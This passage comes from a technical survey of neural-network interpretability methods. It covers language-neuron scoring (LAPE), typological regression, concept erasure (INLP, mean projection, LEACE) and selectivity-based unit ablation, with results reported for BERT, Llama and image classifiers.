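Neuron D has the same perfect score as A, although it is inactive on more than 99% of Hindi tokens. Tang and colleagues exclude such neurons by requiring an activation probability above a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in Llama 2 70B. They assign each remaining neuron to every language in which it exceeds the threshold.

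Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. In Llama 2 70B, this gave about 23,000 neurons out of 2.29 million. That total follows from the 1% cutoff and would be much the same in a model with no real language neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tries cutoffs from 1% to 5%. The distribution across languages is more informative. English had only 836 neurons, while each of the other six languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,000. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, perhaps because the two languages share characters. Tang and colleagues also found that zeroing a language's neurons mostly harmed the model's performance in that language.

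Counting only whether a neuron is active discards information. A neuron might stay near 1 on English and near 5 on Hindi, which would make it an excellent language detector, but it would be active 100% of the time in both and have the highest possible LAPE. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions instead. If $f^k(v)$ is the density of activation values in language $k$, the overlap between two languages is

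$$S[k,m]=\int\min\big(f^k(v),f^m(v)\big)\,dv,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. The method splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least, and selects the neuron if that overlap is small enough. It finds English neurons that LAPE misses because their distinctive values are negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, 93.3% of the neurons it associates with Chinese also belong to at least one other language, and Japanese is the most common partner.

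Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted LAPE to sparse features. They kept the entropy formula but changed the filters because sparse features are inactive most of the time. A feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text examples in at least one language. They then assign it to every language in which its activation probability is at least half of its maximum, and keep only the features assigned to one language. In Llama 3.2 1B, with 15 languages, 540 of about two million features qualified, most of them in the middle and late layers.

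Verma and colleagues use this method with a cutoff of 80% of the maximum instead of 50%. Suppose a feature is active on 50% of Hindi tokens, its maximum for any language, and 35% of Marathi tokens. Its rate on Marathi is 70% of that maximum, so Andrylie and colleagues would call it shared, but Verma and colleagues would assign it to Hindi alone.

### Scoring a unit against linguistic typology

LAPE shows which languages a unit responds to, but not what those languages have in common. To study that, researchers compare units with a table of linguistic traits, usually from lang2vec, which Littell, Mortensen and colleagues compiled from several linguistic databases (*URIEL and lang2vec*, 2017). It describes each language with numbers from 0 to 1, covering 103 traits of syntax, 28 of phonology and 158 of sound inventory, as well as membership in language families and distances to fixed points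 on the globe.

Verma and colleagues first average a unit's activation over all the text in a language. Each language therefore contributes one data point, however many sentences it has. For each trait, they fit a line that predicts the trait's value $y_k$ from the unit's average activation $x_k$. They use ridge regression, which shrinks the slope to make it more stable. With both variables centred on their averages, the slope is

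$$\beta=\frac{\sum_k x_k y_k}{\sum_k x_k^2+\lambda},\qquad \lambda=1.$$

They fit the line on four fifths of the languages, predict the trait for the remaining fifth, and repeat this until every language has been held out once. In each round, the score on the held-out languages is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_k(y_k-\hat y_k)^2}{\sum_k(y_k-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average of the held-out values. A score of 1 is perfect, and a bad prediction can score below zero. After averaging over the five rounds, they take each unit's highest score within each group of traits, such as syntax, and average these maxima over units.

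Sparse features in Llama 3.2 1B predicted a language's family membership already in the early layers, but predicted phonological traits mainly in the deepest ones. Verma and colleagues conclude that the model builds linguistic abstraction gradually. But the model was trained only on text, so a unit that matches a phonological trait probably does so through spelling or by identifying the language.

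The ridge penalty can also affect comparisons between units because it shrinks the slope more when a unit's activations are small. If $\sum x_k^2$ is 100, the slope shrinks by only 1%, but if the sum is 0.1, the slope shrinks by 91% and the predictions barely differ from the average. A unit with small activations would then score close to zero even if it followed a trait perfectly. Rescaling every unit's activations first would prevent this, but Verma and colleagues don't describe doing so.

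### Few languages and many traits

Verma and colleagues list 11 languages for their romanization tests: Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, English and Spanish. They don't separately state how many languages they used for the typological scores, but 11 is enough to show how the method behaves with a small sample.

With 11 languages split across five rounds of testing, each round holds out only two or three. If all the held-out languages have a given yes-or-no trait, or none do, the denominator of $R^2$ is zero and the score is undefined. To get a score in every round, a trait needs at least five languages that have it and five that don't. Eight of the languages are Indo-European and three are not, so this trait has a defined score in at most three rounds. Verma and colleagues exclude undefined scores, so the remaining evidence comes from very few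 predictions.

Taking the maximum creates a second problem, because a unit can match some trait by chance. If a unit has nothing to do with typology, its average activations put the 11 languages in random order. Five languages that share a trait then have a 0.4% chance of all falling at one end of the order, where a single cutoff would separate them perfectly from the rest. With 103 independent traits like this, the chance that at least one separates perfectly is 36%. The real chance is lower, because many traits are lopsided and many are redundant, as *Less is More* (2025) notes. Cross-validation does not correct for this, because a coincidence that holds across all 11 languages also holds for the held-out ones. Averaging over thousands of units doesn't help either, because chance raises each unit's maximum.

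The inflation also depends on the number of traits in a group. In lang2vec, syntax has almost four times as many traits as phonology, so it has more chances to produce a high maximum. Comparing layers or sets of units on the same traits is safer, since the inflation should be similar for each. Researchers could estimate the inflation with a control task for typology, in which they shuffle the rows of traits among the languages, repeat the whole procedure, including taking the maximum, and see how high the scores go.

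### Family, script and geography

Russian and Bulgarian are the only Slavic languages among the 11 and the only ones written in Cyrillic, so a unit that responds to Cyrillic letters would get the same score for "Slavic" as a unit that tracks Slavic grammar. Word order is similarly confounded with geography. The verb usually follows its object in Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Japanese and Korean, and a unit could match this trait by distinguishing the languages of South Asia, Japan and Korea from the other five. Related languages also inherit traits together, so the four South Asian languages provide less evidence than four unrelated languages would.

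Missing data can strengthen these links. On average across its sources, lang2vec has values for only 34% of syntactic entries and 42% of phonological ones. Littell and colleagues offer a version that fills the gaps using related, nearby and similar languages. In their example, a language like Slovak would get most of its missing syntax from relatives such as Czech. The filled-in values were right 93% of the time in their tests, but this method necessarily makes traits follow family and geography more closely. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024) found that 43% of the 4,005 languages it examined had no syntactic information. The large languages in most model studies are usually better documented, although *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that Grambank, a newer database, has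 no entries for German or Spanish.

A language's family and location can predict much about its traits by themselves. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to fill in missing traits. The models did not do well enough without further information, but they beat every baseline when the prompt included evidence from related and neighbouring languages. A unit's typological score therefore needs to be compared with what family and location could predict without the unit.

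Some earlier studies had stronger designs in this respect. *Learning Language Representations for Typology Prediction* (2017) trained a translation model on 1,017 languages and used its internal vectors to predict traits, with particular gains for word order and case marking. *From Phonology to Syntax* (2018) held out whole language families. For example, its classifier could predict traits of Austronesian languages without having seen any of them, which rules out copying from close relatives. The study also found that what the vectors encoded depended heavily on the training task. Vectors from a part-of-speech task encoded word order, but vectors from a task about sounds did not encode the phonological traits in the database. Because both studies describe a whole language with one vector, they do not show which units inside a model carry the information.

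### What the scores can support

The label "Hindi neuron", when based on LAPE, describes how often a neuron fires on Hindi compared with the other languages in the sample. A typological score is less direct, since it relates the neuron's average activations to a table of language features.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one, while *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence that a property is absent. The second view fits a one-neuron regression better, because such a regression would miss a property that the model spreads over several units.

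For some purposes, decodability is all that matters. Ravichander and colleagues note that probes are useful when another system will take a model's representations as input, because that system can use whatever information they contain. Andrylie and colleagues built such a system, which identifies the language of a text by counting active language-specific features in Llama. It performed about as well as fastText, an established tool, and would work equally well even if Llama never used those features to generate text.

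## Removing a property from a representation

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe detects, researchers can erase that property from a layer's activations and run the rest of the model on the result. If the model relies on the property, its predictions should get worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) named this test and applied it to BERT. The erasure acts on directions that run through a whole layer, so it doesn't test whether the model uses a particular unit.

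### Iterative nullspace projection

The erasure method in that study was iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. A linear probe for a two-valued property has a list of weights $w$, and its score for an activation vector $h$ is $w^{\top}h$. The score depends only on the part of $h$ that lies along $w$, so subtracting this part blinds the probe:

$$h'=h-\frac{w^{\top}h}{w^{\top}w}\,w.$$

With $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $h=(3,\,1)$, the score is 2.6. The projection turns $h$ into $(1.44,\,-1.08)$, which scores 0. The vectors that score 0 make up the probe's nullspace.

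Another probe might still find the property after one projection. If two units are duplicates and the first probe uses only one of them, the projection leaves the other intact. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe's accuracy came within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

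A probe for a property with many labels has a list of weights for each label, so every round removes many directions. Dependency labels, which mark grammatical relations such as subject and object, have 41 values in the data. Erasing the information about them took 18 rounds and removed 738 directions from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 entries.

As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage as removing the property, they conclude that there is no evidence the model uses it. They also tried restoring the property by attaching to each erased vector 32 numbers that identify the correct label, then retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the damage. This test is lenient, because retraining with the labels raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when they had erased nothing.

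### Results for BERT

BERT is trained to fill in blanks, but in the main experiment it was given the whole sentence and only had to reproduce each word, which it did with 94% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues then erased six properties from its last layer, one at a time. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
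|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could identify where phrases start and end from BERT's representations with 83–85% accuracy, but erasing this information did not reduce word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2–94.3% after. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random control lowered it by only about 4 points. Restoring the part-of-speech labels raised accuracy to 97.3%. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that BERT's output layer uses parts of speech.

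Dependency labels appear to matter most, but removing the same number of random directions also cut accuracy, to 12.3%. Removing that many directions badly damages the vector regardless of which ones are chosen. Giving the labels back to the model restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also destroyed other information.

Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance across the six properties (p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to settle this, because a rank correlation over six items has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The result also depends on how one scores the probe. The correlation between raw probe accuracy and the damage from removing a property is −0.09. But 86% of words have the same named-entity label, so a probe can score well on that property while learning little. If we instead use the probe's gain over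 guessing the most common label, the correlation is 0.77.

Removing more directions also did more damage in every case, from 22 directions up to 738. Elazar and colleagues therefore do not rank the properties by importance.

*Probing via Prompting* reports a similar mismatch for five properties in GPT-2, an early text-generating transformer. For each property, it removes the 96 of the model's 144 attention heads (the parallel parts of its attention blocks) that are most important for recovering that property, rather than erasing directions. Ranking the properties by probe accuracy gives a different order from ranking them by damage, but the two orders have a rank correlation of 0.7. Most of the damage did not depend on which heads were removed. Removing 96 random heads raised the loss by 3.52, and removing the chosen heads raised it by 3.62 to 4.22.

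The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. When BERT filled in blanks, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while the random controls lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. Erasing the boundaries in layers 5 to 7 caused the largest losses, so the model may have finished using them by the last layer.

Erasing part-of-speech information in the same task mainly affected function words. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%, a difference that an average over all words hides. In some sentences "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say".

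### Finding the encoding that a model uses

If erasing a property has no effect, the task may not require it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* by choosing a task that a model cannot solve without using the subject's grammatical number. BERT fills the gap in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys ... to the movies", and succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". BERT usually succeeds, so it must use the subject's number somewhere. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model uses it, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model does not use it.

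Probes could decode a noun's grammatical number almost perfectly from every layer. Lasri and colleagues used INLP to erase number from the subject, one layer at a time. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell by 22 to 32 points for erasures up to layer 6, and not at all from layer 9 on. Erasing number at the gap where the verb belongs had almost no effect up to layer 8, but lowered accuracy by 9 to 33 points in layers 9 to 12. Except at the input embeddings, removing equally many random directions lowered accuracy by at most one point.

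The number therefore reaches the gap by about layer 8, mostly through other words in the sentence. Until then, BERT relies on the number encoded in the subject for this task. In later layers, a probe can still read it from the subject, but BERT no longer relies on it there.

BERT also encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions at the subject or the noun directions at the gap did no harm. This is a stricter control than erasing random directions, because the erased directions carry number elsewhere in the model. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together predicted number very accurately for both, yet erasing its directions at the gap had little effect. From the probe alone, a researcher might have concluded that BERT uses one shared encoding of number.

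*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses nullspace projection to study how a language model tracks objects that a text puts into boxes and takes out again. Probes detected a signal that an object had been removed, but erasing this signal changed the model's answers only when it was done at the token that names the object, not at the token that names the box.

### Incomplete and unspecific erasure

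Erasing only part of a property can hide a model's use of it, and removing other information along with the property can make the model seem to use it when it doesn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists both as weaknesses of amnesic probing.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe is likely to pick up other information when the property correlates with the model's main task. Suppose a vector has two entries, $m$ and $p$. The model predicts a person's profession from the sign of $m$ and ignores $p$, which encodes gender. Because gender and profession correlate in the data, a probe for gender might learn the weights 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1. Projecting out this direction replaces $m$ with

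$$m'=0.64\,m-0.48\,p.$$

Before the erasure, the model made the same prediction for two people with $m=1$. If one has $p=2$ and the other $p=-2$, their new values of $m$ are −0.32 and 1.6, and the model assigns them different professions. The erasure has made the model depend on gender, and the resulting errors would look like evidence that it had already done so. Kumar and colleagues show that this can happen even if $p$ alone identifies gender perfectly, because a probe that also uses $m$ may separate the groups by a wider margin.

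Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of error with separate probes, which they train on other data and then apply to the altered vectors. An erasure is complete if the probe for the erased property gives all $k$ possible values the same probability. With $\hat P$ for the probe's output and $U$ for equal probabilities,

$$\text{completeness}=1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat P,U),$$

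where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The other measure compares the probe's output for a different property before and after the erasure:

$$\text{specificity}=1-\frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat P_{\text{after}},\hat P_{\text{before}}),$$

where $m$ is the largest distance possible. Canby and colleagues call this measure selectivity, in yet another sense of that word.

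They tested several methods on BERT's last layer with the same agreement task. The target property was the subject's number, and the other was the number of a noun between the subject and verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". At its best setting, INLP had a specificity of 0.78 and a completeness of 0.33, which means the probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83% on average.

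AlterRep, a method that uses the same probes to turn singular into plural and vice versa, had a completeness of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.72. With most settings, it reversed nearly all of BERT's verb choices. Replacing the subject's number therefore gave much clearer evidence that BERT uses it than erasing it did.

INLP's low completeness is partly due to how Canby and colleagues measured it. Their main probes were nonlinear, but INLP removes only what linear probes can read, and its completeness was higher when they used linear probes. They also point out that every subject in an English sentence has a number, so a probe trained on ordinary vectors may respond unpredictably to a vector with number erased. This is also a problem for amnesic probing, because the rest of the model receives the same unfamiliar vector.

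In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found a case in which the erasure must have been incomplete. Their models judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single noun phrase. The correct answer depends on how the two phrases are related (for example, a dog is an animal) and on whether the context reverses the inference, as a negation does. Erasing both properties together lowered the accuracy of three versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by at most 2.3 points.

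Rozanova and colleagues then erased the correct answer from the representations of three versions of RoBERTa. In the first, a probe's accuracy at recovering the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's own accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2%. The model's accuracy rose by 0.1 points in the second version and fell by 16.5 points in the third.

A model cannot be right 78% of the time if its input contains no information about the answer. If the layers after the erasure were linear, they would be a successful probe, and INLP would have continued. RoBERTa's standard classification head includes a nonlinear layer, which might have used information that the linear probes missed.

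Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removes too little when a property has only two or three labels and the vector has many dimensions. Removing the same small number of random directions also had no effect, so the usual control could not reveal the problem. The same concern applies to phrase boundaries in BERT, which also have two labels.

The reverse test keeps only the directions that the probes found. Accuracy recovered faster with the directions for the correct answer than with random ones. But as few as three random directions were sometimes enough for full accuracy, so this test needs many random draws for comparison.

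### Mean projection and LEACE

INLP removes many directions because each round removes the direction of the probe's weights, which can differ from the direction in which the property changes the units. In the earlier noise example, with $h_1=s+n$, $h_2=n$, $s=\pm1$ and $n=\pm3$, the best probe has weights of 1 and −1. Projecting out this direction leaves both units equal to $s/2+n$, from which another probe can still predict $s$ with 75% accuracy. A second round sets both units to zero, which erases the noise along with the property.

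Mean projection instead takes the average vector for each label, subtracts the average of all other vectors, and removes the direction of the difference. In the example, the two averages are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so mean projection sets $h_1$ to zero. This removes the property in one step and leaves the noise in $h_2$ unchanged.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that equal averages are exactly what an erasure needs. No linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, the average vector is the same for every label. Many linear transformations achieve this, and LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least:

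$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mu).$$

$\mu$ is the average vector, and $W$ rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. $P$ picks out the part that varies with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In the example, LEACE subtracts exactly $s$ from $h_1$, so both units equal $n$.

Typological alignment depends only on such averages. If researchers used LEACE to erase language labels from a layer, the theorem implies that every unit would have the same average in every language, so no unit could predict a typological trait. Most of the variation between sentences within a language would remain.

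Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions for the three properties, while mean projection and LEACE each removed 41, 45 and 12. The table gives word accuracy in percent after each erasure, with the random control in brackets. Without erasure, accuracy was 94.1%.

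| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted erasure for two of the three properties, so by the original study's rule there was no evidence that BERT uses those two. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted erasure clearly did more damage than random removal for all three, but the effects were much smaller than in the original study. Erasing coarse parts of speech caused a drop of 7 or 4 points, depending on the method, compared with 32 originally. For two of the properties, the drop was about twice as large with mean projection as with LEACE, so the size of the effect depends on the method even when both methods find one.

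The erasure method can also change which layer appears to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, LEACE had its largest effect in layer 11 and INLP in layer 6. INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17.

Another weakness of erasing a property from a single layer is that later layers can rebuild it. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. LEACE changes the representations so little that Belrose and colleagues could apply it to every layer in turn.

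Erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, which roughly doubles the perplexity per byte, while random erasure left the loss unchanged. An older method that does not minimize the change to the representation raised the loss to 3.24. After erasure with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models tested did worse than a baseline that predicts tokens from their overall frequency alone. Losing only part-of-speech information should not raise the loss that much, so even LEACE probably pushed these models into states that they never reach on ordinary text.

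*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE's guarantee covers a classifier's average loss, and that a linear score may still rank examples by label better than chance. It also describes a later method, SPLINCE, which equalizes the classes' average activations while preserving the covariance between the activations and the main task's label. This addresses the problem Kumar and colleagues identified, but only for a task the researcher named in advance.

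## Ablating neurons chosen for their selectivity

Researchers can rank a layer's units by how strongly they respond to one class, then ablate the highest-ranked ones instead of erasing directions from the layer. If encoding predicted use, ablating these units would do the most damage. From 2018 onwards, researchers tested this on image classifiers and got results that seemed to contradict one another.

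### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated units in three image classifiers. One was a plain feed-forward network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other two classified photographs from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets. They were convolutional networks, which apply small filters at every position in an image. A unit in these networks is the full set of outputs from one filter, so ablating it switches that filter off across the whole image.

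For each unit, they calculated

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one.

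A unit with a low selectivity score can carry more information about the class than a unit with a high score. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A unit with an activation of 6 on five classes and 0 on the rest scores 0.38 and provides 1 bit of information about the class. A unit with an activation of 6 on one class and 0 on the rest scores 1 and provides 0.47 bits. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with mutual information in place of the selectivity index and got similar results.

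Morcos and colleagues zeroed one unit at a time and measured the rise in the network's loss over all test images. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating others. They concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance and suggested that highly selective units might be harmful.

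Morcos and colleagues' use of zero ablation may have made selective units look less important. A perfectly selective unit in a ten-class task is already at zero on 90% of the images, so zeroing it changes nothing there. Mean ablation, which sets the unit to its average activation, would change its activation on every image and add a false signal to most of them. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 and found mean ablation significantly more damaging, but used zero ablation for all their other experiments.

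### Overall and per-class accuracy

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage to individual classes. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places, and one of its units responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

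When every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the class drops, so losing 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues summarized each unit by the largest drop in any class's accuracy when that unit was removed. This drop was more than 10 points for over half of the units in the last convolutional layer, but removing any one of that layer's units lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

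The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will be above zero even if the ablation doesn't target any particular class. Suppose removing a unit changes the network's answer from right to wrong on 5% of images and from wrong to right on another 5%, at random. With 200 test images per class, the largest drop would average about 7 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random directions in the same layer and taking the largest drop in the same way. Removing units damaged individual classes more than removing random directions did.

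They also compared both kinds of damage with selectivity. Ablating more selective units tended to cause a smaller overall drop, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but a larger drop for the worst-hit class. The two studies therefore agree on what they both measured.

Selectivity was less successful at predicting which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was ablated. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on three networks to predict that class from a unit's selectivity for each class, then tested it on two other networks. It was right for 38% of units, compared with less than 1% for random guessing among 365 classes. A bed detector helps to recognize youth hostels as well as bedrooms, so ablating a unit may not do the most damage to the class that activates it most.

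More recent studies have found similarly specific damage outside image classification. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) used LAPE to find neurons associated with particular classes in an audio model. Zeroing 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than zeroing random neurons did.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a cleaner test in a model that fills in Sudoku grids. Each test board had two cells that each had only one possible digit, and the model split its probability about equally between them. Mean-ablating the neurons associated with the cell it was about to fill lowered the probability of the correct digit by 0.59 on average over 1,000 boards. The score for the other cell rose slightly. Filling either cell was a correct move, so measuring only the share of correct moves could have missed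 the effect.

### Single and cumulative ablation

The results also depend on whether researchers remove units one at a time or in groups. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) uses cumulative ablation, which removes more and more units in order of a score, because removing one unit often has a negligible effect in networks with redundant units. The paper cites an experiment in which removing two units together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

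They worked with small fully connected networks and averaged each result over 35 or 50 of them. Their selectivity score first reduces a unit's activation to on or off, $T$, and then compares its distribution for one class with its distribution overall:

$$\max_y D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(T\mid Y=y)\,\|\,P(T)\big).$$

In the ten-class example, the unit active on one class scores 3.3 bits, and the unit active on five scores 1 bit.

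When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units in a network together, selectivity had little or no positive relationship with importance. On MNIST, for example, removing the units with the least information about the class did more harm than removing random units. But when they ranked each layer separately, the more selective and informative units mattered more, at least in networks with the common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. They explain the reversal by Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. A made-up example with four units shows how this works:

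| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Rise in error after ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | early | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | early | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | late | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | late | 0.7 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units the rank correlation between selectivity and importance is −0.6. The same reversal could occur in real networks, because selectivity generally rises with depth, and Morcos and colleagues found that ablations did more damage in early layers than in later ones.

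Simpson's paradox cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network was concentrated in the early layers and did not come only from combining layers. Amjad and colleagues used networks without convolutional filters and removed units in groups. Either difference could explain their more favourable result.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. For each class, they repeatedly removed whichever unit lowered that class's accuracy the most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. The result shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units. It doesn't show that a selectivity score would find those units, because they were chosen by how much their removal lowered accuracy.

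The effects of ablating single units in a large network can be too small to rank reliably. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that the resulting changes in accuracy are close to the noise level. The paper also finds that units with the largest weights have the largest effects when tested individually, but units with small weights contribute substantially as a group.

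A random control therefore has to match the selected units in more than number. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) studies models that use recorded speech to classify people as cognitively impaired or not. Because there are only two classes, any ablation that makes one less likely makes the other more likely, so almost any group of neurons can look specific to a class. For each group, the researchers drew 20 random groups with the same number of neurons in every layer. For the groups with the largest effects, they also drew controls whose neurons were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. Matching layers removes the problem in the table, and matching activity reduces zero ablation's bias towards units with large activations.

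### Training networks to be less selective

An ablation cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because it removes them from a network that learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing the training. They added the average selectivity of the units, $\mu_{SI}$, to the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

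A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting and left out the output layer, which has to be selective.

| Network and dataset | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | no clear change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | none |
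| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times | about −2 |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | −0.5 |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | about −1 |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. In ResNet18, accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 25% at the strongest setting.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading a selective signal over several units, each of which would look unselective on its own. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations of units. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the signal had not just been spread across units. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the most selective combinations stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty. Class information has to be available somewhere near the output for the network to answer correctly.

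Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for these networks to classify images. "Necessary" and "sufficient" here describe what a network must learn, and the experiment doesn't show which units an ordinary network uses after training. The network with the bed detector depends on it to recognize bedrooms, even if another network could learn to recognize them without one.

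If networks can do without selective units, it is unclear why they develop them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks as they trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (the first pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

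When Ranadive and colleagues penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training, the networks were significantly less accurate. When they began the same penalty after one to five epochs, accuracy was almost the same as without it, even though the penalty was several times stronger than the strengths at which accuracy had begun to suffer in the earlier study. They suggest that selective units give the network a crude early solution, which it later replaces. Rewarding selectivity during the first epochs brought no further improvement.

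The ablations by Ranadive and colleagues support this only in part. Removing the most selective units did more damage early in training than later, most clearly in one group of middle layers, while the damage from removing random units hardly changed. But in the early and middle layers, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage of training. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage throughout. They removed units cumulatively and within one group of layers at a time, so removing units in groups does not always make the selective ones look important. However, they measured overall accuracy on 1,000 classes, which would hardly change if the damage were limited to a few classes.

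### Ranking neurons in language models

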